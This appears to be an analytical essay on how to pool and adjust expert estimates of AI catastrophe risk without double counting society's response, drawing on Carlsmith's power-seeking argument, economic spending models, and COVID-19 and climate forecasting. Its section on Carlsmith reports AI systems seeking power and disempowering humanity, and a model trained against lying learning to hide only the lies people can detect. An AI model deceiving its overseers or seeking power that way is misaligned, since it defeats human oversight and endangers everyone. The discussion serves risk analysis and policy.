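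When an expert's probabilities are inconsistent, the pooled estimate can also depend on whether the analyst repairs them before or after averaging. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines two influenza experts whose probabilities that a pandemic will and won't come don't add up to 100%. One says 50% and 10%, and the other says 20% and 60%. If the first gets 40% of the weight, and the analyst repairs each pair by adding the same amount to both numbers, the pooled chance of a pandemic is 46% in either order. If the analyst instead multiplies both numbers by the same factor, the result is 48.3% when the repair comes first and 44.4% when it comes last. Pettigrew proves that the order doesn't matter when averaging is combined with the additive repair, or geometric pooling with the multiplicative one, so an analyst who averages can avoid this discrepancy by repairing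 additively.

### Why business as usual needs a date

Business as usual means the practices of a particular time, and those practices may soon change. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law.

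Calls and bills can raise *q*, but they don't change *a* unless people act on them. A law would change *a*. Suppose the experts in the running example give a business-as-usual estimate of 30% in a December 2026 survey, and the response they had in mind becomes law and takes effect in 2027. If someone repeats the survey in 2028, their business-as-usual estimate will be 10%, because the law will be part of present practices by then. Averaging the two estimates gives 20%, which mixes two baselines even though everyone assumed business as usual and said so. To bring the first survey up to date, the analyst should replace its *a* with its *b*.

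Setting a date for the baseline leaves some questions open. One of the three proposals, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would take 18 months to bring most of its measures into force. Anyone running a survey the day after it passed would have to specify whether business as usual included those measures. They would also have to specify whether effort stays level or continues to grow, the ambiguity that bothered Ord. A usable instruction might read: "Assume that laws passed by 1 December 2026 take effect as scheduled, that no others pass, and that company safety policies and spending stay as they were on that date."

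The response needs to be specified with the same care. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, whereas Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. An expert could reasonably give a different *b* for each, so a question about what happens "if Congress regulates AI" would again produce estimates that assume different responses, which is the problem conversion is meant to solve.

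### Alternatives to a single number

An analyst who doesn't trust any conversion can publish a separate estimate for each scenario. In a comment on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, David Kristoffersson called for risk estimates for different scenarios: the path Ord had in mind, a better one in which society acts more wisely, and a worse one in which it makes major mistakes. His colleague Michael Aird made a similar case in the comments on *Database of existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020), which has a separate sheet for conditional estimates. Aird thought that, if all estimates were equally accurate, pairs of estimates would be the most useful for decisions, such as the risk if a community of donors and researchers does nothing and the risk if many of its members devote their careers to the problem.

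One reader worried that a stranger given an all-things-considered estimate of a 5% chance of everyone dying might dismiss the speaker as a crackpot, or accept the 5% as fate because it already allows for everything people will do. The reader thought that "10% if humanity doesn't take this seriously" would be more likely to make the stranger think. Aird preferred to keep the 5% and add that the risk would be 1% if humanity takes the problem somewhat more seriously than expected, and under 0.1% if it takes it as seriously as it should. Aird also pointed out that the 10% warning doesn't rule out a 10% risk *with* action, so the warning alone gives nobody a reason to act.

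Even several scenario estimates may not be enough for a conversion to a business-as-usual baseline. Aird's three figures, which were only illustrative, can't be converted because they include *u* and two versions of *b*, but not *a* or the probability of either response. A full set would give a risk and a probability for every scenario, as Greenblatt's table of five plans does. More figures also mean more conditions for people to omit. In 2021 Aird worried that the database might encourage this by drawing more attention to the numbers than to the wording and context around them.

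*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes tools other than probability. For example, suppose a six-sided die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three hidden sides. Only one side is known to have a star, so *Belief* in a star is 1/6. Only two sides are known to lack one, so its *Plausibility* is 4/6. The gap between the two is ignorance. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, and also to ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

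The answers could distinguish experts who give the same probability. In Lohn's notation, an expert gives three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. Both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] therefore give 25%, but the first expert claims to know a great deal and the second almost nothing. Conversely, two experts with the same Belief in catastrophe could give probabilities that differ by a factor of 250 if they disagreed about the evidence against it.

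The method fits uncertainty about society's response rather well. An expert who puts the risk at 30% without a response and 10% with one, and has no idea whether it will come, could report a Belief of 10% and a Plausibility of 30%. This keeps both estimates without making the expert invent a *q*. Turning these answers back into a probability requires care, however, because the expert's list would be [0.1, 0.7, 0.2], for which Lohn's formula gives 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. With these estimates, that is the all-things-considered risk only if the response has an 87.5% chance of coming, which the expert never claimed.

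Combining estimates from several experts is even harder. Lohn describes two established rules for combining independent evidence, *Dempster's rule* and *Yager's rule*, which handle conflict differently. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and assign the rest to certainty that it won't happen, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 4.2%, while Yager's rule gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If they instead assign the rest to ignorance, both rules give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming and that people have less practice estimating Belief than probability.

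Neither Dempster's rule nor *logarithmic pooling* corrects for experts having answered different questions. Suppose two people share the beliefs in the running example, but they answer different questions, so one reports 30% and the other 18%. If neither admits any ignorance, Dempster's rule combines their estimates into 8.6%. This is lower than the 10% they both expect even if the response comes, because the rule treats each person's doubts as independent evidence against a catastrophe. For experts who have studied the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which here gives 23.5%, the same as the geometric mean of odds. Lohn had not yet seen anyone explore Belief and Plausibility for AI risk, so a first survey could ask for both under a stated response assumption.

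## Counting the response twice

An analyst should apply the response discount only once, to a business-as-usual estimate. In the running example, the 40% discount turns the 30% business-as-usual estimate into the all-things-considered estimate of 18%. Applying the discount again, to the 18%, gives 10.8%. That is close to the 10% risk that would remain if the response were certain, although the expert gave it only a 60% chance. The same mistake would cut Ord's total from 1 in 6 to 1 in 12, even though he had already allowed for society probably acting.

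To see what the 10.8% amounts to, we can work out which response probability would produce it. Two discounts reduce *a* to *a*(1 − *D*)². Setting this equal to *a* − *q*′(*a* − *b*), the all-things-considered estimate of someone who gives the response a probability of *q*′, leads to

*q*′ = *q*(2 − *D*)

If *q* is 60% and *D* is 40%, *q*′ is 96%. Applying the discount a second time therefore amounts to assuming that a political response is nearly certain, when the expert thought it only somewhat more likely than not.

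If *q*(2 − *D*) is greater than one, the result is lower than any response probability could justify. Suppose the expert had given the response an 80% chance. The all-things-considered estimate would be 14%, the discount would be 53%, and applying it twice would give 6.5%, which is below the 10% risk the expert expects even if the response comes. With this expert's *a* and *b*, double counting gives an impossibly low figure whenever *q* is above about 63%.

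### The right discount for a mixed average

Half of the experts in the mixed survey gave all-things-considered estimates, so their average of 24% already includes part of the discount. Applying the full 40% discount gives 14.4%, which is 3.6 points too low. Applying no discount leaves the average 6 points too high.

The mean of a mixed pool is *a*(1 − (1 − *s*)*D*), where *s* is the share of experts who assumed business as usual. The target is *a*(1 − *D*). Dividing the target by the mean and subtracting the result from one gives the discount that is still due:

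remaining discount = *sD*/(1 − (1 − *s*)*D*)

| Share assuming business as usual (*s*) | Mean | Remaining discount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 0% | 18% |
| 25% | 21% | 14% | 18% |
| 50% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| 75% | 27% | 33% | 18% |
| 100% | 30% | 40% | 18% |

When *s* is one half, the right discount is 25%, because the 6 points that still have to come off are a larger share of 24% than of 30%. Applying half of the original discount, or 20%, gives 19.2% instead of 18%.

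If the experts disagree about the danger, *s* has to be weighted by their business-as-usual estimates instead of being a simple headcount. Suppose again that the worried half of a group puts the business-as-usual risk at 50%, the calm half puts it at 10%, and everyone's discount is 40%. The worried half accounts for 50/60, or 83%, of the total of the business-as-usual estimates. If only the worried half assumed business as usual, *s* is 83%, the remaining discount is 36%, and the mean falls from 28% to the correct 18%. If only the calm half did, *s* is 17%, the remaining discount is 10%, and the mean falls from 20% to 18%. A headcount would put *s* at 50% in both cases and give means of 21% and 15%.

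An analyst who has the individual answers can convert each one separately instead of using this formula. The formula is for an analyst who has only a published mean and some evidence about how people read the question. If that evidence shows only that *s* is between a quarter and three quarters, a mean of 24% becomes an all-things-considered estimate between 16% and 20.6%. The formula doesn't work for medians. If the experts agree about everything except how to read the question, the correct adjustment to the median is either the whole discount or none of it.

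### Correcting experts who have already corrected themselves

A reader of *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* might reasonably conclude that forecasters expect too little of society, and so might lower the forecasters' published figures. The right correction depends on how likely each forecaster thought the response was. In the table, the reader accepts the expert's 30% and 10% and puts the probability of the response at 60%.

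| Response probability the expert used | Published estimate | Correction that gives 18% | Result of a 40% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | Lower by 40% | 18% |
| 20% | 26% | Lower by 31% | 15.6% |
| 40% | 22% | Lower by 18% | 13.2% |
| 60% | 18% | None | 10.8% |
| 90% | 12% | Raise by 50% | 7.2% |

The full discount is right only for an expert who left the response out entirely, as in the first row. An expert who has the bias and gives the response a 20% chance has still included some of it.

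An expert's written reasons can help to place them in the table. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett discusses a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky argued that there is "no fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence, meaning that no single event will make everyone recognise that it is time to act. An expert who accepts that argument has probably used a low *q*, and a reader who rejects it can recalculate with a higher one. If an expert expects governments to react strongly to the first serious accident, their estimate needs little or no correction.

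### A model with the response inside its stages

A model that multiplies several probabilities can include society's response without giving it a separate probability. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) argues from six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. The premises concern AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy.

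| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
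| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Society's response affects premises 3, 4 and 5. Carlsmith gives premise 3 only 40%, partly because he expects regulation, legal liability and public backlash to make doubtful systems less attractive, and ordinary testing to reveal many of their faults. Premise 4 could fail if people respond adequately to *warning shots*, his term for cases in which weaker systems misbehave and people catch them. He expects a good number of these before any trillion-dollar disaster. He gives premise 5 only 40% even after such a disaster, because it is possible that the world "gets its act together at that point".

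He says society could respond to a serious incident with product recalls, new laws, international agreements or even global bans on some systems. He points out that accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and that people have held back from cloning humans. But he thinks relying on warnings would be too optimistic. Penalising a system for lying may teach it only to avoid lies that people can detect, and more capable systems will be better at predicting what people will notice, so the warnings may stop before anyone has solved the problem. He also worries about the example of climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. The 5.1% therefore already includes his views on whether people will respond and how well the response would work.

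A further 40% discount would reduce the estimate to 3.1%, the same effect as lowering premise 5 from 40% to 24%. A modeller might have good reasons to think that society would contain the damage 76% of the time instead of 60%, but those reasons must be about what happens after AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. A general belief that people respond to danger is not enough.

Adding a seventh premise, "society fails to respond adequately", can cause the same error less visibly. If the premise goes at the end of the chain, its probability should be close to 100%, because society has already failed to respond adequately if humanity has permanently lost power to AI. The premise could instead go between premises 4 and 5, with a probability of, say, 60%. Premise 5 would then be conditional on an inadequate response, so its probability would have to rise. If an adequate response always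 prevents the loss of power, premise 5's probability rises from 40% to 40%/60%, or 67%, and the final answer is still 5.1%.

To apply a response discount properly, a modeller would first have to estimate the premises' probabilities assuming no further response. If, for illustration, premises 3, 4 and 5 rose to 50%, 80% and 60%, the product would be 11.9%, and the published 5.1% would imply a discount of 57%. The modeller can either apply the discount to 11.9% or use 5.1% without it.

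Society's response is harder to spot in a shorter version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix. Its three premises have probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. The last premise is that misaligned systems will disempower humans on a catastrophic scale. It doesn't mention laws or warnings, but the 20% has to include their effects.

A modeller who disagrees with one of the premises can replace its probability. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, superforecasters who assessed the same argument gave the loss of power in premise 5 a probability of 5% instead of 40%, and put the overall risk at 1%. Substituting their 5% and keeping the other five probabilities would reduce the 5.1% to about 0.6%. This is a much larger change than a 40% discount, but readers can see exactly where the disagreement is. The superforecasters'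 lower figure may reflect doubts about how capable AI will be as well as confidence in society, so it doesn't measure society's response alone.

None of these figures is stable. Carlsmith's own estimate had risen above 10% by May 2022, and he got results from about 1% to about 40% by trying low and high values for the premises. A mistaken 40% discount still matters within so wide a range, because double counting always lowers the estimate, whereas errors in the premises can move it in either direction.

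### Economic models that start from zero effort

To decide how much to spend on reducing a risk, economists need to know how large it would be if nobody spent anything. If they instead use a published estimate of *u*, adding mitigation to the model can count the response twice. For example, suppose a charity is considering a campaign that would guarantee the response in the running example. The response removes two thirds of the risk, so an analyst who starts from 18% will expect the campaign to reduce the risk by 12 points, to 6%. The campaign would actually reduce it by 8 points, from 18% to 10%. If there were no chance of the response without the campaign, the reduction would be 20 points, from 30% to 10%.

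Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, is clear about the starting point. In this model, the chance of extinction falls as spending rises:

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αNx*)

Here *δ*₀ is the risk with "zero mitigation effort", *φ* is the share of it that unlimited spending could remove, *N* is the number of people, *x* is how much each person spends, and *α* measures how effective the spending is. Jones chose 1% for *δ*₀ as a fairly conservative figure for a one-time risk over the next decade or so, and assumed that unlimited spending could remove half of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

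Jones cites the survey by Grace and colleagues, with its medians of 5% and 10%, to show that experts take the risk seriously, but doesn't use either number as *δ*₀. The paper doesn't discuss whether the survey's respondents had allowed for a response from society. The 1% used for *δ*₀ is an assumption about a world with no mitigation, so including mitigation separately doesn't count it twice.

Somebody who reuses the model with a published estimate could easily make this mistake. Jones also reports results for a *δ*₀ of 0.5%, which show how much it would matter. Suppose the risk with zero effort is 1%, but a modeller enters an all-things-considered estimate of 0.5%. The recommended spending falls from 15.8% to 8.3% of GDP. The modeller will report a remaining risk of 0.39%, but the actual risk at that level of spending is 0.78%.

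At lower risks, the error can make any spending look unjustified. With Jones's other assumptions, a zero-effort risk of 0.4% would justify spending about 6% of GDP a year, but entering 0.2% instead would justify spending nothing.

Even a business-as-usual estimate is slightly too low for *δ*₀, because present practices include some safety work. An all-things-considered estimate can be the right starting point if the model covers only spending beyond what the expert expected. The modeller then has to estimate how effective that extra spending would be, and it may achieve less per dollar than the first spending does.

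In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate p(doom), an informal name for the probability of an AI catastrophe, from four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over the most important decisions, that its goals conflict with human flourishing, and that an AI with good goals at first can't be corrected later. Setting all four to 50% gives a p(doom) of 19%, which they list beside a published estimate of 20% by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Other published figures in their table range from under 0.01% to over 95%. They warn that the component probabilities are their own illustrations and that readers shouldn't attribute them to the people quoted.

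They write that whether anyone can align such an AI will depend greatly on what people do today, including investing in safety research. They don't say whether the published figures already factor in such actions, so the list may mix business-as-usual and all-things-considered estimates. The tournament superforecasters' 0.38%, for instance, is probably an all-things-considered estimate.

Their main calculations don't depend on this. They estimate what share of its consumption society would give up every year to eliminate a risk of a given size. On one set of assumptions, including 30% annual growth and a 3% discount rate, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5% of consumption. They chose the 10% as an input and don't reduce it to account for society's response, so this isn't double counting either.

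The published estimates matter more to Growiec and Prettner's argument that society spends far too little on safety, because the argument relies on experts often putting the risk above 10% while spending is close to zero. If some of those experts had already allowed for society's response, the risk without one is higher than their figures suggest, which would strengthen the argument. A reader who lowered the published figures because governments will probably regulate AI might count that response twice and weaken the argument unfairly.

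### When an expected response arrives

News about a response can also lead to double counting. Suppose the response in the running example, which removes two thirds of the risk, becomes law and takes effect. A modeller might cut the current estimate of 18% by two thirds, to 6%. The correct new estimate is 10%, because the 18% already reflected the expert's belief that the response was likely.

Since *u* = *a* − *q*(*a* − *b*), an all-things-considered estimate already includes a share *q* of the response's effect. Here the full effect is 20 points, from 30% to 10%. Sixty percent of that, or 12 points, was already in the 18%, leaving 8 points for the news. The more people expected the response, the less its arrival should change their estimates:

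| Response probability before the news | Estimate before | Estimate after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 10% | 67% |
| 30% | 24% | 10% | 58% |
| 60% | 18% | 10% | 44% |
| 90% | 12% | 10% | 17% |

The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that a government would restrict an AI release by 2030. If the experts' catastrophe forecasts took this into account, they already include roughly half the effect of such a restriction.

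Less decisive news should change the estimate less. If a bill passes one chamber of a legislature and *q* rises from 60% to 70%, *u* falls by a tenth of 20 points, from 18% to 16%. If the law that passes is weaker than the one the expert had in mind, the estimate should move to the risk under that law, which could be well above 10%.

Bad news about society's response should raise the expert's estimate. If the news is that the response will never come, the estimate should rise 12 points, to 30%. Before any news, the expert saw a 40% chance of that rise and a 60% chance of an 8-point fall, so the expected change was zero. If the expected change weren't zero, the expert would already have a reason to move the estimate.

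The estimate may also need to rise when nothing happens. Suppose the 60% consists of a 20% chance that the response comes in each of the next three years, and it would work equally well in any of them. If two years pass without it, either it comes in the third year, which originally had a 20% chance, or it never comes, which originally had a 40% chance. The response probability is now one third, and *u* has risen to 23.3%. A modeller who lowers the estimate after every new law, but doesn't raise it when expected laws fail to appear, will gradually become too optimistic.

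### Leaving out a discount that is due

People who worry about counting society's response twice can end up not counting it at all. The Harvard audience's 50% is close to a business-as-usual estimate, so quoting it as a forecast leaves out the amount by which society's response should lower it.

In the running example, omitting the discount gives 1.67 times the correct answer, and applying it twice gives 0.6 times the correct answer. The two errors are equally large as ratios, though the first is larger in percentage points.

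For a mixed average, which error is smaller depends on *s*, the share of experts who assumed business as usual. With a 40% discount, applying all of it comes closer to the right answer if *s* is above 37.5%, and applying none comes closer if *s* is below that. This is a reason to find out what the experts assumed rather than settle for the smaller error. A government may also care more about underestimating a catastrophe than about overestimating it.

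### When a second discount is justified

A second discount can be right if it covers a response the expert left out. Suppose the expert's 18% allows for national regulation but not for an international treaty. An analyst gives the treaty a 25% chance and thinks it would halve the remaining risk. If the treaty is equally likely with and without national regulation, the extra discount is 25% × 50%, or 12.5%, and the estimate falls to about 15.8%.

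But the two responses may not be independent. If countries would sign the treaty only after regulating AI at home, the treaty can happen only in futures where the risk has already fallen to 10%. Out of 100 futures, 40 have no response and a 30% risk, 35 have regulation alone and a 10% risk, and 25 have both and a 5% risk. The average risk is about 16.8%, so the right extra discount is only 7%.

An expert may also have expected a weaker version of the same response. Suppose another expert agrees that the risk is 30% without regulation and that regulation has a 60% chance of passing, but imagined a weak law that would leave a 20% risk. That expert's all-things-considered estimate is 24%. If the law would instead reduce the risk to 10%, and its chance of passing is still 60%, the estimate should fall to 18%, a 25% reduction. Applying the full 40% discount for the strong law would give 14.4%,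 because it would count the effect of the weak law twice.

In each of these cases, the safest method is to recalculate *u* with the new response included. The discount is one minus the ratio of the new *u* to the old one.

A reader may have other reasons to lower an expert's figure, such as suspecting that people who choose to work on AI risk are unusually worried about it. Lowering the figure for that reason isn't double counting, unless the suspicion is only that these experts underestimate how well society will respond.

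### Checks for double counting

A modeller can find most of these errors with a few tests:

- Set the response probability to zero. The model in the running example should return 30%. If it returns 18%, someone has entered an all-things-considered estimate as the baseline.
- Set the response probability to 100%. The model should return 10%. Starting from 18% and removing two thirds of the risk would give 6%, which is too low.
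- Work out the response probability that the final figure implies, which is (*a* − result)/(*a* − *b*). The double-counted 10.8% is above the 10% minimum, so it looks possible, but it implies a response probability of 96% when the expert said 60%.
- For each stage of a multi-stage model, write down what would make that stage fail to happen. If the answer includes people noticing the danger and acting, the stage already contains some of the response.
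- Average the estimates that would follow good and bad news, weighted by their probabilities. The result should equal the current estimate. If good news would lead to 6% and bad news to 30%, the average is 15.6%, which doesn't match the 18%.
- If nobody can find out whether a published 18% already allows for the response, run the model with and without the discount and report both 10.8% and 18%.

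## How epidemic and climate modellers handled mixed assumptions

Epidemic and climate modellers also have to decide what to assume about society's response. Epidemic forecasters can compare their forecasts with what happens a few weeks later, and climate modellers write their assumptions down as equations. Both fields have therefore learned things about mixed assumptions that would be hard to learn from AI catastrophe estimates.

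### A COVID-19 forecast built from mixed assumptions

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined forecasts from dozens of teams into a single *ensemble* forecast each week. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, explain that the hub asked for "unconditional" forecasts, which average over everything that might change, including policy and behaviour, and so are the epidemic version of all-things-considered estimates. Most teams instead submitted forecasts that depended on particular assumptions, some of them unstated. Of the 28 models in the evaluation, seven explicitly assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change.

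CDC's web page *Forecasts of Total Deaths* (2 July 2020) lists 18 forecasts that assumed existing control measures would stay in place and nine that made various assumptions about how distancing would change. Columbia University's model, for example, assumed that contact between people would rise by 5% a week for two weeks. CDC states on the page that its ensemble combines both kinds of forecast.

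The forecasts were hard to sort by their assumptions. Five of the 18 teams said they made no specific assumption about interventions, but CDC listed them with the teams that assumed existing measures would stay in place. It also put a model from the company Predictive Science in the group that assumed distancing would change, even though the model's description says current interventions will not change. CDC's earlier plots, *Observed and forecasted cumulative COVID-19 deaths in the US*, had a third category for forecasts that didn't depend on any particular intervention, but that category was gone by July. These teams had written down their assumptions, so an analyst who has to infer the assumptions behind AI estimates from a survey question should expect to make more mistakes.

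The hub first averaged the teams' forecasts at each *quantile*, as *Ensemble Forecasts of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) in the U.S.* (Ray, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2020) describes. If one team thought there was a 97.5% chance of fewer than 4,000 deaths and another put that limit at 8,000, the ensemble's limit would be 6,000. From late July 2020 the hub used the median of the teams' quantiles instead. Neither method converts the forecasts to a common baseline.

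Even so, over 79 weeks the ensemble's forecasts of deaths one to four weeks ahead had 39% less error than a simple baseline that projected the latest weekly count forward. The ensemble was also more accurate overall than any of its component models. Its 95% intervals contained the actual number of deaths 90% of the time. It did worse at turning points, when it tended to forecast too few deaths as a wave rose and too many as the wave fell.

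The short horizon probably explains why the mixture did so little harm. Many of the people who would die within four weeks had already caught the virus, so a change in policy could not change the total much. Suppose next week's forecast is 5,000 deaths if behaviour stays the same and 4,900 if people become more careful. An equal mixture gives 4,950, which is 50 away from either forecast. If the forecasts for 20 weeks ahead are 5,000 and 1,000, the mixture gives 3,000, which is 2,000 away from either.

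The hub's record is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times their error at one week. Ray and colleagues point out that long-term forecasts have to predict changes in mitigation and behaviour as well as the spread of the disease. Case forecasts were also less reliable than death forecasts, and cases react to behaviour sooner than deaths do. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that in September 2021 the hub's main ensemble stopped forecasting cases more than a week ahead. New variants and patchy data also made forecasting harder, and the evaluation didn't measure how much of the error came from the teams' different assumptions.

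The ensemble's success is therefore not a good argument for averaging mixed AI estimates. Those estimates often cover decades, which gives society time to change the outcome, so the business-as-usual and with-response estimates can differ greatly. The hub also found out within weeks whether its average was accurate, which nobody can do for a pooled estimate of AI catastrophe by 2100.

### Giving every team the same scenarios

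A second project, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, began in December 2020 and looked months ahead. It collected projections of what would happen if certain things were true, which *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes from forecasts of what will happen. In each round, the organisers consulted public health officials, wrote four scenarios, and asked every team for projections under all four.

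The scenarios nearly always came from a two-by-two table. One factor might be high or low vaccine uptake, and the other a more or less transmissible variant. Between four and nine teams took part in each round, projecting 12 to 52 weeks ahead. The hub then pooled the projections for each scenario separately, so each average combined only projections based on the same stated assumptions.

The hub also changed how it pooled projections. Suppose one model projects 100–200 hospital admissions and another projects 500–600. Averaging their quantiles gives 300–400, a range that neither team expects. The *linear opinion pool* averages the probabilities instead, giving each team's range half the weight, so the pooled projection still shows that the models disagree. From the fourth round, the hub used a version that drops the highest and lowest probabilities at each point before averaging. The linear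 opinion pool is less useful for a single yes-or-no event such as an AI catastrophe, because it is then just the mean of the experts' probabilities.

Identical scenarios did not remove every difference in interpretation. In the thirteenth round, the scenarios specified how long immunity lasted on average and how low it could fall, but not the exact path of its decline, and some models were very sensitive to that path. The models disagreed substantially and the projections were poor, even though later research supported the assumptions about immunity.

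The MIT panel on AI risk used a similar design, but described society's response much more loosely than the hub's scenarios did. The hub's teams discussed each scenario with the organisers before making projections. AI survey organisers could likewise ask a few experts what they think a scenario includes, then tighten the wording before anyone gives a probability.

### Scoring a projection when its scenario doesn't happen

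Both hubs relied mainly on the *weighted interval score*, which penalises a forecast for being vague and for being wrong. For a 50% interval, the score is the interval's width plus four times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval, if the outcome falls outside it. If the interval is 40–60 deaths and 30 people die, the score is 20 for the width plus 40 for the miss, or 60. Lower scores are better. The full measure combines the scores of many intervals with the error of the median.

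When a projection depends on a scenario, a bad score can come from either the model or the scenario. Suppose a team projected 40–60 deaths if 80% of people were vaccinated, but only 60% were. Its score of 60 could reflect a poor model, or a good model applied to a scenario that never happened.

Howerton and colleagues first discarded the weeks after a variant missing from the scenarios began causing more than half of US infections. This removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. They then compared each round's scenarios with what had happened and scored the projections for the closest one. If they could not choose between two scenarios, they gave both equal weight. In total, they scored 292 weeks, 173 of them with two scenarios.

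New variants made the assumptions out of date in seven of the 14 rounds that the hub released, on average 22 weeks into the projection period. The organisers had usually tried to choose high and low values on either side of the true one. Howerton and colleagues judged that they had succeeded for 14 of the 19 pairs that could be checked.

Howerton and colleagues could not check the assumptions most like an assumed response to AI. Early scenarios specified how closely people would follow restrictions such as social distancing, but the researchers found no good data on how well people had complied or how well the measures had worked. So even afterwards, they could not tell which of those scenarios had been closest to reality.

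In the scored weeks, the pooled projections were clearly better than individual teams' projections. Their 95% intervals contained the actual outcome 78–80% of the time, depending on whether the projection was for cases, hospital admissions or deaths, compared with 40–42% for the typical single model. The pooled projections also had 39–58% less error than a model that assumed current levels would continue. They did worse than the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, but those could usually use more recent data.

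Projections for the closest scenario scored best in only 24 of 42 comparisons, which suggests that the scenarios were not the main source of error. In the others, a projection based on less accurate assumptions did as well or better, presumably because errors in the model and errors in the scenario partly cancelled out. Choosing the closest scenario afterwards also favours the projections, as Howerton and colleagues acknowledge, since an ordinary forecaster gets only one attempt. They suggest that rerunning the models with the true vaccination rates and other inputs might be a better test.

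The same approach would prevent unfair judgments of business-as-usual estimates for AI. Suppose an expert applies the running example's estimates to each of 100 smaller AI hazards, with a 30% chance of a serious accident if society does not respond and a 10% chance if it does. Society responds to 60 of the hazards, and 6 of those cause serious accidents; 12 of the other 40 also cause serious accidents. Someone who compares the 30% estimate with the 18 accidents among all 100 hazards will conclude that the expert was much too gloomy. But the estimate applied only to the 40 hazards without a response, and exactly 30% of those caused accidents. Testing the estimate on those 40 alone is fair only if they were otherwise as dangerous as the other 60.

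A survey could also state in advance which events would void its estimates. For example, a business-as-usual estimate might lapse if a law requiring approval for new AI models took effect. People would then know not to count the later absence of a catastrophe as evidence against the estimate.

But the hubs could score forecasts against thousands of outcomes, from many states and weeks, whereas a global AI catastrophe would happen at most once. If society did respond, no one could observe what would have happened without the response, as with the Y2K bug. The probability of a response is easier to test. For instance, the LEAP panel gave a 25% chance that a government restricts an AI release by 2028, and that question will have a clear answer. A good record on such questions would be some reason to trust an expert's judgment of politics, but not their estimate of how dangerous AI is.

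### Emission cuts built into climate baselines

Climate researchers have argued over what a baseline should contain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, used *reference scenarios* to show how emissions might grow without climate policy. The cuts needed from policy were the difference between emissions in a reference scenario and a safe level of emissions.

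Pielke, Wigley and Green (2008), in *Dangerous assumptions*, a commentary in the journal *Nature*, argued that this made the task look too small. The reference scenarios included no climate policy, but they did include a great deal of technological progress that would reduce emissions anyway. The argument starts from four factors that multiply together:

emissions = population × GDP per person × energy per unit of GDP × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

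Technology mostly affects the last two. Pielke and colleagues held both at their 1990 levels and let population and income grow, which gave a *frozen-technology baseline*. They then calculated how far emissions up to 2100 would have to fall below that baseline to stabilise carbon dioxide at about 500 parts per million. For the median IPCC scenario, the answer was 2,011 billion tonnes of carbon:

| Source of the reduction | Share | Billion tonnes of carbon |
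|---|---|---|
| Technological progress already in the reference scenario | 77% | about 1,550 |
| Climate policy | 23% | about 460 |
| Total | 100% | 2,011 |

The task was therefore less than a quarter as large when measured from the reference scenario as when measured from frozen technology. The share of the task built into the baseline ranged from 57% to 96% across the scenarios they examined. They thought it was optimistic at best to assume progress on this scale. All the scenarios had energy use per unit of GDP falling between 2000 and 2010, and most had carbon per unit of energy falling too, but both rose in the first half of that decade, partly because of rapid development in China and India.

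A two-part reply on the environmental news site Grist rejects the argument. The first part, *a decarbonization story part 1*, objects that Pielke used "decarbonization" in a different sense from the IPCC, and argues that the historical record contradicts the commentary's main conclusions. The second, *a decarbonization story part 2*, denies that the IPCC made dangerous assumptions about spontaneous progress.

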